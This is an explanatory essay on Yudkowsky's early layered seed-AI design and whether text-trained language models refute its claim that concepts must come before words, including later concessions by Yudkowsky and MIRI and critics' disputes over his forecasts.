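# Whether concepts learned from text refute the concept-before-language view of intelligence

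## What is the concept-before-language view, and what would count as refuting it?

The concept-before-language view holds that a mind first forms concepts from experience and then learns words as labels for them. For example, it sees enough chairs to form a category of chair, then learns a word that calls up that concept in its own mind or someone else's. Stronger forms of the view add that engineers must build minds this way. Around 2000, the view shaped a detailed design for a general artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed on paper.

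Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, took the opposite approach, training them on an enormous body of text before anything else. These models write fluently and appear to handle at least some concepts, and critics have taken that success as a refutation of the older, concept-before-language view. Whether it is one depends on which version of the view they mean, because the view combines claims about human beings, all possible minds, text, engineering and timing.

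### A design that put words last

In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit best known for its warnings about advanced AI. In its early years he was planning to build a "seed AI". In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site he later founded, says such a program is expected to start with minimal intelligence and improve itself over many rounds until it matches or passes human reasoning. Neither definition mentions human language.

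Yudkowsky (2001), in the mailing-list post *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, argued that no amount of grammatical structure will produce a thought if there are no concepts behind the words. In his account, thoughts consist of concepts, concepts rest on the senses, and the senses rest on code. He suggested that language is the knowledge of syntax that turns a stream of words into a structure of concepts. Someone who hears "green hotdog", for example, first calls up the concept of a hotdog, then applies green to it, and ends with a picture of a green hotdog in the visual cortex. Yudkowsky thought the best part of the mind's representational power lay in that picture.

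A year later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI; Yudkowsky, 2002) expanded the chain into a design with five layers. It is the fullest statement of the view as a plan for building a mind. The paper appeared in 2007 in a volume edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin (Yudkowsky, 2007).

### Systems that began with words

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it only to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Before the text reaches the network, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The token numbers are arbitrary. "Hamburger" might be 8,213 and "chair" 40,977, and swapping the two before training would change nothing of substance.

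At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its error at that position is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's parameters over a very large quantity of text to reduce the total error, without any labels for what the tokens refer to.

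A talk published by the think tank Antikythera helps explain why predicting the next word should be demanding. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a table of counts that uses one preceding word to predict the next needs 30,000 rows and 30,000 columns, and it can complete "humpty" well. A table that uses two preceding words needs 27 trillion cells, nearly all of them empty, because most three-word combinations never occur. Counting also helps little with a sentence like "After Ballmer's retirement, the company elevated…". As the speaker points out, the next word there depends on knowing that the company is Microsoft and that Satya Nadella succeeded Steve Ballmer.

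The example makes it plausible that knowledge of the world helps a model predict text well. It doesn't show what form that knowledge takes inside the network, because a model trained on many reports of Nadella's promotion could complete the sentence by recalling their wording.

Researchers call a pattern of activity inside the network a representation when it carries information about something. In practice it is a long list of numbers that the network computes for each token from that token and the ones before it, so "bank" gets one list after "river" and another after "savings". A concept in the ordinary sense also has to be a reusable category, one that helps us recognise instances, combines with other categories and supports inference. We need experiments to find out whether any of a model's representations meet that standard.

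### Five claims that can fail separately

The concept-before-language view comes apart into five claims.

1. In humans, concepts come before words. Infants who began to sort things into kinds only after they had heard names for those kinds would refute it.
2. Any mind needs sensory experience to form concepts. A system that had no senses of any sort, human or artificial, and formed concepts anyway would refute it.
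3. Text alone does not carry enough to recover meaning. A learner that received only text and worked out what its words are about, beyond which words keep company with which, would refute it.
4. Engineers must build the lower layers, senses and then concepts, before language. A system that used language well although nobody had first built those layers would refute it.
5. Fluent language will therefore arrive late, close to general intelligence or after it. A machine that conversed fluently while it was still far from general intelligence would refute it.

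LOGI presents Claim 1 as an account of words, which it describes as tags in sound, writing or gesture that people use to invoke concepts. The claim is worth testing for the first and most basic concepts. Applied to every concept, it would be too easy to refute, since most people learn concepts like "inflation" or "quark" by being told about them. Yudkowsky cites work by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke which found that young infants look longer at scenes in which an object seems to break the rule that things persist through time. Because he credits this ability largely to the visual system and not to learned concepts, this apparent evidence of thought before speech does not establish the claim on his own terms. He also holds that human thought and language evolved together, which complicates the idea that concepts came first and words second in humans.

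He is blunt about claim 2: "An AI needs sensory modalities". His reason is that a mind abstracts its concepts from experiences. But the senses need not be human. He thought an early AI would do better with a sense fitted to a simulated world of billiard balls than with an imitation of human sight. So a machine without eyes or a body is not automatically a counterexample to claim 2.

Claim 3 generalises LOGI's argument against semantic networks, which are hand-made webs in which a program's symbols get their supposed meaning from links to other symbols. Yudkowsky argued that if every symbol in such a web were given a random new name, nobody could work out whether "G0025" used to mean hamburger or chair. Extending this argument to text in general is a large step, because a big collection of text holds vastly more structure than any hand-made web.

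Claims 2 and 3 are distinct, though easy to confuse. A text-only learner that recovered meaning and formed concepts would refute both. But a mind might conceivably form concepts from pure mathematics, without senses or text, which would refute only claim 2.

Claim 4 is about the order of work. LOGI requires each layer to rest on the one beneath it, and Yudkowsky calls trying to build a high-level process without its supporting layers the most debilitating mistake in AI. His project plan, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed the same order. The parts had to work in isolation first, and then work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with all the machinery arranged in advance. Any test of Claim 4 depends on whether it means that engineers must build the layers or only that a mind must have them. A network might develop something like lower layers during training, without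 anyone having designed them, which would refute the first claim but not the second, weaker one.

Claim 5 is a forecast, and is less well documented than the rest. A version of it appears in *RE: Seed AI (was: How hard a Singularity?)*, an exchange on SL4, a mailing list devoted to such projects. One participant predicted that an AI would at every stage understand program code far better than human speech and writing, since the AI "lives right next to source code". Even this exchange contains the opposite prediction, that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could drastically improve its own code, and the objection that source code is much more complicated than human language.

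Testing claim 5 also requires a way to tell when general intelligence has arrived. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is not a single capacity, and that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. If so, there is no clear date at which AI comes "close to general intelligence". It is safer to compare fluent language with particular abilities, as the SL4 participants did with programming.

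### What a single counterexample can settle

Claims 2, 3 and 4 are claims of necessity. They rule out concepts without senses, meaning from text alone, and language without the lower layers first. One working system that does what a claim rules out is enough to refute it, even if the system is expensive or poorly understood. A model's failure to form some concept from text is much weaker evidence, because the model may be too small or poorly trained, and a better one might succeed.

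The same working system would not affect claim 1, because a machine that gets from words to concepts is not evidence that infants do. Yudkowsky also treated these as separate questions in 2002. He wrote that an AI's development need not repeat human evolution, and he thought it permissible, though perhaps unwise, to depart from evolution's methods.

It also would not show which route is best, which depends on how the routes compare in cost, reliability and how well the builders understand what they have built. In the opening part of LOGI, Yudkowsky calls intelligence without senses "a bad approach" because the field had tried it and it had not worked. He then concedes that this argument is far too general, since it would count equally against intelligence without two legs, and that the first AI researchers were not inherently absurd to try. Later he states flatly that an AI needs senses.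 One machine could refute that later claim, but refuting the milder one would require comparing finished systems of both kinds, and nobody has built the layered design.

Definitions can also make claim 2 impossible to refute. In LOGI's strict sense, a concept is a pattern that a mind abstracts from sensory experience and can apply again to sensory imagery, so a system that has only received text lacks concepts by definition. A loose definition of "sense" would protect the claim too. LOGI allows a sense for computer code, so a defender might reply that an LLM has a sense for text. But if receiving tokens were enough, every system with an input would have a sense, and no observation could count against claim 2. LOGI requires a sense to have layers of feature detectors that can also run in reverse to form mental images. A fair test of claim 2 therefore uses the ordinary meaning of "concept"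 and does not count merely receiving tokens as sensory experience.

### Why the newest models are weak evidence about text

The main confound for claims 2 and 3 is that the leading models of 2026 learn from more than text. Developers train most of them on images as well. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that runs its repair and gets back a failed test has had contact with something besides human writing. This resembles Yudkowsky's recommendation for teaching concepts to a young AI, which was to set it small challenges in a simulated environment that it could pass only by forming the concept in question. When such a model shows a firm grasp of colour or of cause and effect, we cannot tell from its success alone how much of that grasp came from text.

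The evidence on claims 2 and 3 must therefore come from text-only models, or from comparisons that isolate the contribution of text. A researcher can compare two models that differ only in that one also received images, or test one model before and after reinforcement learning. Many text-only models are older and smaller than the current leaders, so their successes are more informative than their failures. And if adding images improves a model, that shows images help with the task, but the text-only version may already have had the concept.

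## What did the layered seed AI design say about words and concepts?

LOGI's account of thinking starts from a phrase, "light bulb", but gives words only a small role. Yudkowsky called his theory deliberative general intelligence. By deliberation he meant the process that people notice as an inner commentary, the sentences they silently speak and hear while they work on a problem. He believed that most of the substantive work of intelligence happens through this process, but that the sentences are only its surface, and most of the paper describes what has to lie beneath them.

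### Five levels

The bottom level is code, which corresponds to neurons in a person. Programmers write it directly, and Yudkowsky wanted them to put very little of the mind's content there. He thought good programmers had dangerous reflexes for this work because they solve a problem by turning their own thoughts about it into instructions. In AI, they therefore tend to write a program that solves the problem when they need to build a mind that could solve it.

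Sensory modalities, or senses, sit on top of the code. A sense picks out features in layers, from simple contrasts up to whole objects, and mainly finds what stays the same while the raw signal changes. If you tip your head slightly, every receptor in your eye may receive a different signal, but the scene looks almost the same, and if you tip a chess pawn, you still see the same pawn. Yudkowsky took another example from the psychologist Roger Shepard. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along some five to seven dimensions, so three kinds of colour receptor are too few to tell all surfaces apart. Natural daylight varies along only three dimensions, so three colour channels are exactly enough to correct for it, which is why a surface looks the same colour from midday to sunset.

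The third level consists of concepts. Vision can recognise one pawn in two positions, but seeing two butterflies as the same kind of thing requires a concept. A mind forms a concept by noticing what a group of experiences has in common and storing the shared pattern for reuse. Evolution did not build knowledge of butterflies into the visual cortex, and Yudkowsky thought programmers should not try to build such knowledge into an AI. He ranked hand-coding what a mind ought to learn as the second-worst error in AI, after leaving out the lower levels.

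Thoughts are the fourth level. A thought is a structure of concepts that builds or alters a mental image. The mind discards the thought after use but keeps the concepts. Yudkowsky summarized the middle levels of the design as "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented."

Deliberation, the top layer, is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something. Each thought changes the mental image, which then suggests another thought. Someone who is surprised to notice that X is a Y will tend to ask why, and the question then brings possible answers to mind.

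In Yudkowsky's account, each level makes the next one computationally feasible. A mind that had to find concepts in raw pixels, without features to work from, would need an impossible amount of computation. A mind without concepts would have the same problem searching its beliefs for one that could help with a goal, because it would have no categories to search by.

### What happens when someone pictures a triangular light bulb

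Yudkowsky asks his readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. When he first tried it, he saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges and the bulb's base on the square side. He then reconstructed the steps his mind must have taken to produce that image, which he guessed took under a second in total.

The phrase "triangular light bulb" calls up two concepts, and the mind has to apply "triangular" to "light bulb", not the reverse. It then has to select the shape of the triangle it remembers and ignore the colour and line width. A triangle is flat and a light bulb is three-dimensional, so the two conflict, and the mind replaces the triangle with a neighbouring concept, the pyramid. The concept of a light bulb includes the fact that bulbs are made of glass, and a glass pyramid would have edges sharp enough to cut, so the mind rounds them off in the final image.

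The triangular light bulb is a good counterexample to the formal-logic view of concepts, in which combining two categories means taking the things that belong to both. Nothing is both a flat triangle and a light bulb, yet most people can easily picture a triangular light bulb. Doing so involves adjusting one concept to fit the other.

It is weaker as support for the idea that concepts need senses. Yudkowsky admitted that introspection is unreliable and said that he offered the exercise to introduce his ideas, not as evidence for them. For evidence, he cited findings from psychology and neuroscience that imagined patterns can leave visual after-effects like those of real patterns, only fainter, and that forming a mental image activates the primary visual cortex. These findings suggest that people use their visual system when they imagine things, but they don't show whether a mind built differently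 would have to do the same.

### Three demands on a concept

In this theory, each concept has at its core a stored pattern that Yudkowsky called a kernel. He set three requirements that a kernel has to meet at once. It has to both recognise instances of the concept in sensory input and change a mental image to fit the concept. It needs enough internal structure to combine with other concepts, as "triangular" does with "light bulb". And a mind has to be able to learn it from experience with a feasible amount of computation. He thought the difficulties of meeting these requirements multiply rather than add.

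Yudkowsky used the concept "red" to explain where he expected neural networks to fall short. He granted that a network could learn to recognise red from examples, and called this relatively trivial. Imposing red on an image is harder. If you imagine a red lemon, it keeps the lemon's curved surface, texture and shading. Yudkowsky pointed out that the obvious way of training a network to do this would reward the wrong result, because a separate network that had learned to recognise red would probably score a flat red patch in the outline of a lemon higher than the realistic lemon. He allowed that general-purpose networks might conceivably learn the task, but he strongly doubted that human minds form concepts that way. He suspected that people have a single pattern for each concept, which they use both to recognise it and to impose it.

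Yudkowsky sketched a mechanism for the simplest cases. Suppose an AI plays a game in which it must find the objects that open a lock, and all of those objects are red. If it plots their colours in a three-dimensional colour space, they form a tight cluster. The AI can then store the cluster's centre and a measure of its spread. To recognise red, it checks how close a new object's colour is to the centre, so some reds count as more typical than others. To imagine something red, it loads the central colour into the image. Yudkowsky knew that this method was limited, because it looks at one feature at a time and would miss any concept that depends on how two features vary together.

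### How an AI would learn "five"

A mind can get the concept "red" almost directly from vision, but not the concept "five", at least if it has no built-in ability to count. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has to work out what makes the strings "hcfrb", "yhumd" and "exbvb" similar, and different from "ndaxfw" and "qiqa". The first three each have five letters, but nothing in the AI's perception of a string corresponds to how many letters it has.

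His solution was a procedure. The AI remembers one group of five things and pairs its members with the members of a new group, using each member only once. If neither group has anything left over, the new group is also a five. To reach that procedure the AI would need several simpler concepts first, and LOGI gives a path of seven steps:

1. Objects persist, and do not vanish or appear for no reason.
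2. A useful object can be in only one place at a time, so one peg fills one hole. This gives the AI the idea of a unique correspondence.
3. A complete mapping leaves nothing unpaired.
4. Together these give a one-to-one mapping, which we would call "the same number as".
5. The AI notices that all the right answers to some task match one remembered group in this way, and forms the concept "five".
6. It may then notice that the same relation sorts all groups into classes, which turn out to be the natural numbers.
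7. It forms the general concept of number, which the paper leaves out for lack of space.

A built-in counter would be much easier to give the AI, but Yudkowsky argued that it would leave the AI with a poorer concept. A counter designed for billiard balls would not count groups of balls, events that reach the AI through two different senses, or the AI's own thoughts unless the programmer had anticipated each case. The AI also could not take the counter apart and reuse it. With the pairing procedure, small changes produce useful new concepts. Requiring something to be left over in the new group gives "more than five", and comparing two new groups with each other gives "the same number as".

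The first of these defects in ready-made knowledge, which he called opacity, is that the AI cannot modify what it did not build. The second, isolation, is that the AI lacks the related concepts it would have picked up while building that knowledge itself. For example, an AI that was given "triangle" but never formed "pyramid" would be less likely to manage the triangular light bulb.

The AI would learn through microtasks, Yudkowsky's name for small challenges in a simulated world. In one version, the AI controls one of several simulated billiard balls. It faces a series of gates, each with several options, and chooses an option by steering its ball into the button beside that option. In the lesson on "five", the right option is always the one with five balls, whatever their size, position or movement. The AI succeeds when it passes ten gates in a row on the first attempt. With two options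 per gate, the chance of doing this by luck is 1 in 1,024. In an earlier lesson, on one-to-one mapping, the AI must divide nine pegs among groups of four, three and two holes before it can place any of them.

Yudkowsky saw that an AI might pass such a test without learning the concept. If it spends roughly the same time on each object it sees, it could pass by learning "things that take about 20 milliseconds to understand". He noted a similar problem in research on infants, where an experiment that seemed to show babies responding to the number of shapes in a display turned out to show them responding to the total length of the shapes' outlines.

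Yudkowsky also acknowledged a circularity in the plan. An AI must already understand what a button is before it can take a lesson that uses buttons, so the programmers would have to supply some temporary concepts by hand. They would also have to design a graded series of tasks for each complex concept, which he conceded would be a major expense. LOGI reports no working program that learned "five", or anything else, in this way. Yudkowsky described the paper's account of intelligence as descriptive rather than constructive.

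### Words as tags for concepts

Once an AI or a person has a concept such as "five", a word gives them a short way to refer to it. The sound "five" stands for the pairing procedure and everything the mind learned along with it. Yudkowsky described communication as a sequence of translations. A speaker begins with a complex mental image and describes it to herself as a structure of concepts. She replaces each concept with her community's word for it, orders the words by shared rules of syntax, and speaks them. The listener uses the same rules to rebuild the structure, which then produces an image in the listener's mind.

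Syntax shows which concept acts on which. In "triangular light bulb", the listener knows from the word order to apply the adjective to the noun. In "That is a telephone", "that" refers to something already under discussion, and the rest of the sentence describes it. Yudkowsky thought that listeners process syntax before meaning because syntax is faster to process, but that they can use meaning to reject a structure that makes no sense.

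On this account, a sentence contains very little by itself. It is more like instructions for combining concepts the listener already has. A listener who lacks the concepts receives only the tags and their order, which is also all that a language model receives from text. If Yudkowsky was right about sentences, the most direct explanation for the success of such models would be that the order of the tags carries much more information about the concepts than he supposed.

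In April 2001 Jim Fehlinger wrote that he could not tell whether an earlier design document by Yudkowsky treated language as the stuff of intelligence or as a by-product of it, and that he found vague hints of both. Yudkowsky declined to choose, joking that he must be a "post-post-cognitivist". On the related question of whether his design belonged to symbolic AI or to connectionism (the tradition of neural networks), he answered "No" and called the choice a false dichotomy. But his green hotdog example, from the same post, treats language as a by-product, since the thinking happens in the concepts and syntax only combines them. He conceded that pure deduction can sometimes represent a fair amount without any images, but insisted that learning new concepts requires the ability to reconstruct what the senses would deliver.

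### Thinking without pictures, and without sentences

LOGI allows for thoughts that never become images. We can reason about an object when all we know is that it costs $1,000. If we then learn that the object is red, and we believe that all penguins are green, we can conclude without picturing anything that it isn't a penguin. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why an AI would still need senses. We know that red excludes green because we have seen both colours. Some steps of reasoning need no images, but a whole train of thought may still need them. And abstract reasoning often borrows from the senses through metaphor, as when a programmer thinks of an if-then instruction as a fork in a path.

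One objection to the point about red and green is that people write about colours, so a reader might learn from text, rather than by sight, that the two exclude each other. The appeal to metaphor is harder to answer because it concerns what the mind does while it reasons, not where its facts came from.

LOGI's account of how language evolved also involves the ability to hold a concept in mind with nothing present to attach it to. Rats and chimpanzees can learn to connect a signal with an action or a state of the world. Yudkowsky guessed that they find it hard to let a signal call up a category by itself and to keep that category ready until something fits it. He suspected that our ancestors first acquired this ability because it helped them think, and that it then made words possible. Thought and language would then have evolved together, each taking over machinery that had developed for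 the other.

Human thought may have come to depend on parts of the language system, for example to keep track of which concept modifies which, or to make thoughts easier to remember and inspect. That would explain why people talk to themselves in sentences when nobody is listening. Yudkowsky's draft treats the overall flow of thinking as serial, one step after another. Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science and neuroscience, questioned this in a reply to Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft on the SL4 mailing list. He believed that thinking is parallel at every level apart from a few bottlenecks, such as speech. If he was right, inner speech is a poor guide to how people deliberate, because its serial order would come from the speech bottleneck.

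Yudkowsky did not think an AI would need inner speech. He argued that although nobody can now separate thought from language in humans, the designers of a new mind could keep them apart. The AI could work directly with structures of concepts if some other part of it did the jobs that language has taken over in people. Conversation with humans "might come much later in development", possibly as an ordinary skill with no special machinery to support it. He still expected developers to try for it as early as they could, because being able to talk to an AI is so attractive.

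The claim is that an AI could become intelligent before it learned to talk, which is weaker than a forecast that fluent language must come late. It leaves open whether a machine could learn to talk first. LOGI comes closest to ruling that out when it describes an "infrahuman" AI, one whose intelligence has the same basic character as ours but is well below it. Yudkowsky proposed that a worthwhile test for this stage is whether people who talk to the AI recognise a mind on the other end. He would hardly have suggested this test if he had expected machines to converse convincingly before reaching that stage. LOGI offers no procedure for how an AI would learn a human language, and it never discusses having one learn from a large collection of text.

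### The target was hand-coded symbols

LOGI is harshest about a style of AI in which programmers typed in knowledge by hand. They often worked in LISP, a programming language that could represent a concept as a bare token such as "hamburger". A program with that token could recognise the typed word but not an actual hamburger. Researchers tried to give their tokens meaning by linking them in semantic networks, which Yudkowsky called "poisonous to AI research". Two of his reasons were that nobody could recover the meanings if the tokens were renamed, and that such networks need an endless supply of facts.

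He illustrated this with a research team that wants a machine to do arithmetic but does not know how computers add. The team stores each sum as a separate fact: two and two make four, twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. A 32-bit number has 2³² possible values, so a complete table of sums for two such numbers needs 2⁶⁴ entries, or about eighteen billion billion. The machine would always lack some piece of common sense about addition, and optimists would blame slow computers. The problem disappears one level down, where the machine needs only a few rules for combining two rows of 32 bits.

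Yudkowsky thought that vision does something similar for common sense about movement. A program built from facts has to be given the fact that anyone who has gone from A to B and from B to C has gone from A to C. A mind that can picture the journey sees this, along with any number of similar facts that nobody has written down.

He admitted that the arithmetic story was partly unfair, since it doesn't prove that real AI projects failed for the same reason. He also noted that a table of sums has regularities that are easy to find, so a Martian who came across it could work out that it was about addition. He believed semantic networks contain nothing comparable. So even in 2002 he accepted that it is possible to work out what symbols stand for when the pattern among them is rich enough. He didn't discuss in the paper whether ordinary text is more like the table or the semantic network.

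The success of language models gives some reason to doubt his explanation that semantic networks failed because they had no sensory system beneath them. It doesn't vindicate semantic networks themselves, because language models are a different kind of system. Nobody types in their knowledge, and their internal representations are far from bare tokens.

LOGI is less rigid about the senses than its slogans suggest. Yudkowsky says his case against "nonsensory intelligence" rests on his hypotheses about what the senses do for a mind. He criticised early researchers for assuming that the senses were irrelevant. He thought they should have found out what role the senses play and then seen whether something simpler could fill it, though he added in an endnote that he could think of no plausible way to do this. So the theory has room for a substitute, and a defender could argue that training on text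 has turned out to provide one.

The senses he proposed were also far from human. In order of difficulty, they were a sense for simulated billiard balls, one for a Go board of 100 by 100 points (a standard board has 19 by 19) and one for computer code. Each would receive exact information about its small world, so the AI could skip most of the work that human vision does to reconstruct objects from light. Two common ways to write a program that computes the Fibonacci numbers look quite different, but Yudkowsky wanted the AI to perceive them as the same piece of code, just as we see a tilted pawn as the same pawn. He didn't discuss a sense for text, but by this standard it would have to perceive two paraphrases as the same statement. That is much more demanding than receiving tokens, and researchers can test whether a model does it.

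### Four ways a model can be tied to reality

Philosophers of AI have often defined knowledge as a correspondence between something in the machine and something in the world. Yudkowsky distrusted this definition, because the correspondence may exist only in the programmer's mind. A programmer who names a piece of data "hamburger" will see a connection that the program makes no use of. He therefore distinguished four grades of what he called binding between a model and reality, each stronger than the one before:

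- A **sensory** binding means that the contents of the model correspond to features of the world.
- A **predictive** binding means that the system can use the model to predict events correctly.
- A **decisive** binding means that it can predict the results of several available actions and choose the best.
- A **manipulative** binding means that it can start from a result it wants and invent a series of actions that leads there.

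In the billiard-ball world, an AI has a sensory binding if its representation of a ball's position matches where the ball is, and a predictive one if it can tell where the ball will roll. It has a decisive binding if it can pick the best of ten shots that someone else has listed, and a manipulative binding if it can devise a shot not on the list.

Yudkowsky applied the scheme to the word "Aisa", the name of an imaginary AI. If a programmer only labels some data "Aisa", the name means nothing to the machine. But he argued that the AI can legitimately say "Aisa is using this rule" if it can detect when it is using a certain rule of thumb, predict what will follow, and shift its computing power towards the rules that work. It can say "I" when modelling itself differs in practice from modelling another AI, for instance because its plans depend on decisions it hasn't made yet.

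The example offers a standard for meaning that does not depend on mental pictures. To have a concept kernel, a system must recognise and alter sensory imagery, which a text-only model cannot do in any ordinary sense. The grades of binding depend instead on what a system can do with its model, and LOGI counts the outcome of any process the system does not directly control as sensory input. A language model that predicts the next token has at least a predictive binding to text. Its success at predicting text does not settle whether it is also bound to the hamburgers and light bulbs that people write about.

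### A separate thesis about many parts

Yudkowsky opened the paper by arguing that intelligence comes from many specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body, and not from one simple principle. Removing a person's heart stops the whole system rather than making it less efficient. He blamed much of AI's history of failure on "physics envy", the hope of finding a single process that would explain intelligence as neatly as an equation explains motion. Neural networks were among his examples of tools that people had mistaken for such a process. He accepted that they could learn a wide range of tasks, but thought this fell well short of general intelligence.

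The two theses are independent. Someone could put concepts before language but reject the need for many designed parts, believing that a single learning process builds every concept from what a robot sees and touches. Someone else could accept the need for many designed parts and begin with the ones that handle language.

Language models challenge this second thesis as well, since a single, simple training goal produces most of their abilities. How serious the challenge is depends on whether the thesis is about the finished mind or how it came about. Yudkowsky believed an AI project was more likely to succeed if people designed the parts to work together from the start, even if the first result was "a complete but imbecilic mind". The success of language models counts against that advice. But he could not have believed that only a designer can produce a mind with many specialised parts, because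 he credited the human mind to evolution, which he described as having no intelligence or foresight. The claim about finished minds could still be true of language models, since training might have produced specialised parts that nobody planned, and the only way to find out is to look inside the networks.

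## What have Yudkowsky and MIRI conceded, and what do critics say was falsified?

Yudkowsky had stopped using LOGI as his working plan by 2005, long before language models gave anyone a reason to criticize it. In advice for would-be seed AI programmers, he wrote that his team would use "LOGI's successor", a theory he called considerably deeper than the one online. Ben Garfinkel quotes the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone able to master the new theory should have had no trouble with the old one, which suggests that he saw the two as continuous, and he did not call LOGI wrong.

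Yudkowsky has been harsher about his early writing as a whole. In a notice to readers, he called most of it "horrifically obsolete" and told them to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier was written by a different person with the same name. He described 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call". He therefore disowned the 2001 mailing-list post about the green hotdog and the 2001 project plan for a seed AI, but it is unclear whether he also disowned LOGI, which he drafted in 2002.

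### The mistake Yudkowsky saw in LOGI

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky explained what he thought had gone wrong. After he put a draft of LOGI online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked much like his view of human intelligence. LOGI described levels of organization in human thinking and proposed no different levels for a machine. Gilliam asked whether he was staying too close to the human pattern. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and answered that it was probably too difficult for human engineers, who would not understand what they were building.

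By 2008 he thought this answer was an excuse. He wrote that someone who really understands a thing can usually rebuild it in almost any shape. People who don't understand flight will suppose a flying machine needs feathers, because birds are their only example.

Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was writing, not because of anything to do with language or neural networks. The story involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen, although it had no mind and had not evolved. Until then he had thought in terms of two contrasting processes, human intelligence and natural selection. The invented third one led him to the more general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He now pictured an AI as a system that takes in sensory information, uses a model to link possible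 actions to outcomes, ranks the outcomes and sends out instructions to act.

This comes closer than anything he said in 2023 to a concession about how a mind has to be built. If the human mind was only a convenient starting point, it gives little support to the claim that every AI needs LOGI's five levels. LOGI had come close to admitting this when it compared a mind without senses to a mind without two legs. But the 2008 post doesn't say which levels a machine could do without, and it doesn't discuss how concepts form or what words do. Although Yudkowsky had given up the human mind as a blueprint, he still put sensory information first.

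### The surprises he and MIRI admitted in 2023

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates a list of numbers for each token. Developers can make the network more capable by adding layers, enlarging them and training it on more text.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky recalled that he used to say stacking more transformer layers would not get all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us", and that people should notice when this happens and say so. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

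Some critics have overstated this admission. One wrote that Yudkowsky had explicitly told Fridman he thought neural networks wouldn't work. When another reader asked for the exact words, the critic quoted the passage about transformer layers, which is about how far developers could take one architecture by making it bigger. Yudkowsky could have said the same about a transformer trained on video from a robot's cameras, so the admission doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about learning from text.

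A MIRI colleague, apparently Rob Bensinger, made a more relevant admission the same year. He was arguing with Matthew Barnett, who thought language models' grasp of human values undermined part of MIRI's case about AI risk. The colleague wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match humans in general science. He called this "an update to some of our models of AI".

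The example matters because it concerns the order in which abilities arrived as well as the date. Someone who expected fluent machines in 2040 and got them in 2020 might have been wrong only about the speed of progress, but expecting scientific ability to arrive first, or at the same time, was a mistake about which ability is easier for a machine to acquire. Strictly, failing to predict something is weaker than predicting the opposite. But a defender of MIRI in the same debate was willing to say that Yudkowsky had expected less progress on language before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and to call that a falsified prediction.

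MIRI's side also insisted that its members had always expected a superintelligence to be very good at predicting what people would write. That is believable, but in the older picture, a machine first becomes very intelligent by some other means and can then predict text. The developers of language models instead trained a machine to predict text and got a good deal of general ability as a result. Someone could have been confident about the first process without ever considering the second.

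### A remark about understanding English

During the debate, Barnett defended someone else's claim that Yudkowsky had once thought AIs would not understand human concepts and preferences until they were superintelligent, or very slightly before. Barnett offered an old forum exchange as "some support".

In the exchange, one participant wrote that a mind able to understand an English sentence would need to be only a little more capable to take charge of the Earth's future. He compared this gap to the difference in intelligence between Einstein and George W. Bush, which he also considered small. He likened anyone who doubted this to a person sixty years earlier who could imagine a computer playing legal chess but not one beating several grandmasters at once. That step had taken a few decades, and he doubted that the step from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take as long.

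These don't appear to be Yudkowsky's own words, because the passage credits him with "a similar point". Barnett was relying on a comment Yudkowsky made in the same exchange. At most, the passage shows an opinion Yudkowsky was sympathetic to.

Another participant in the 2023 debate thought Yudkowsky had meant that superintelligence would arrive soon after machines understood natural language. This reading fits the passage best, because the chess comparison is about the length of the gap between two achievements. If English comes first, we should expect that for a while machines will understand English without controlling the Earth. The passage also limits the wait only loosely, to "a few decades", and that much time has not passed since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

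The remark is still some evidence about the order in which Yudkowsky expected machines to gain abilities. If understanding a sentence is nearly as hard as running the world, then a machine that can do it should already be close to human level, or past it, at most other things. GPT-3 was nowhere near that. A defender could reply that GPT-3 didn't understand English and only imitated people who did. That would make the remark consistent with GPT-3, but useless as a forecast of what machines would be able to say and when.

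### Did Yudkowsky say that neural networks could not work?

Other critics think Yudkowsky was wrong about more than timing. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) disputes Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. As evidence, Pope cites an older post in which, he says, Yudkowsky explained why he did not expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks. Pope immediately describes the post more precisely, as dismissing an argument for neural networks based on their similarity to the brain. One reader replied that Pope had misunderstood and misrepresented the argument.

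In 2008 Yudkowsky compared a circuit board with an abacus. The beads of solder on the board look a little like the beads of an abacus, and the board can add, but it doesn't add because of the resemblance. In the same way, he argued, a neural network's likeness to the brain is no reason to think it will be intelligent. This argument is sound, and someone who expected neural networks to succeed for other reasons could accept it.

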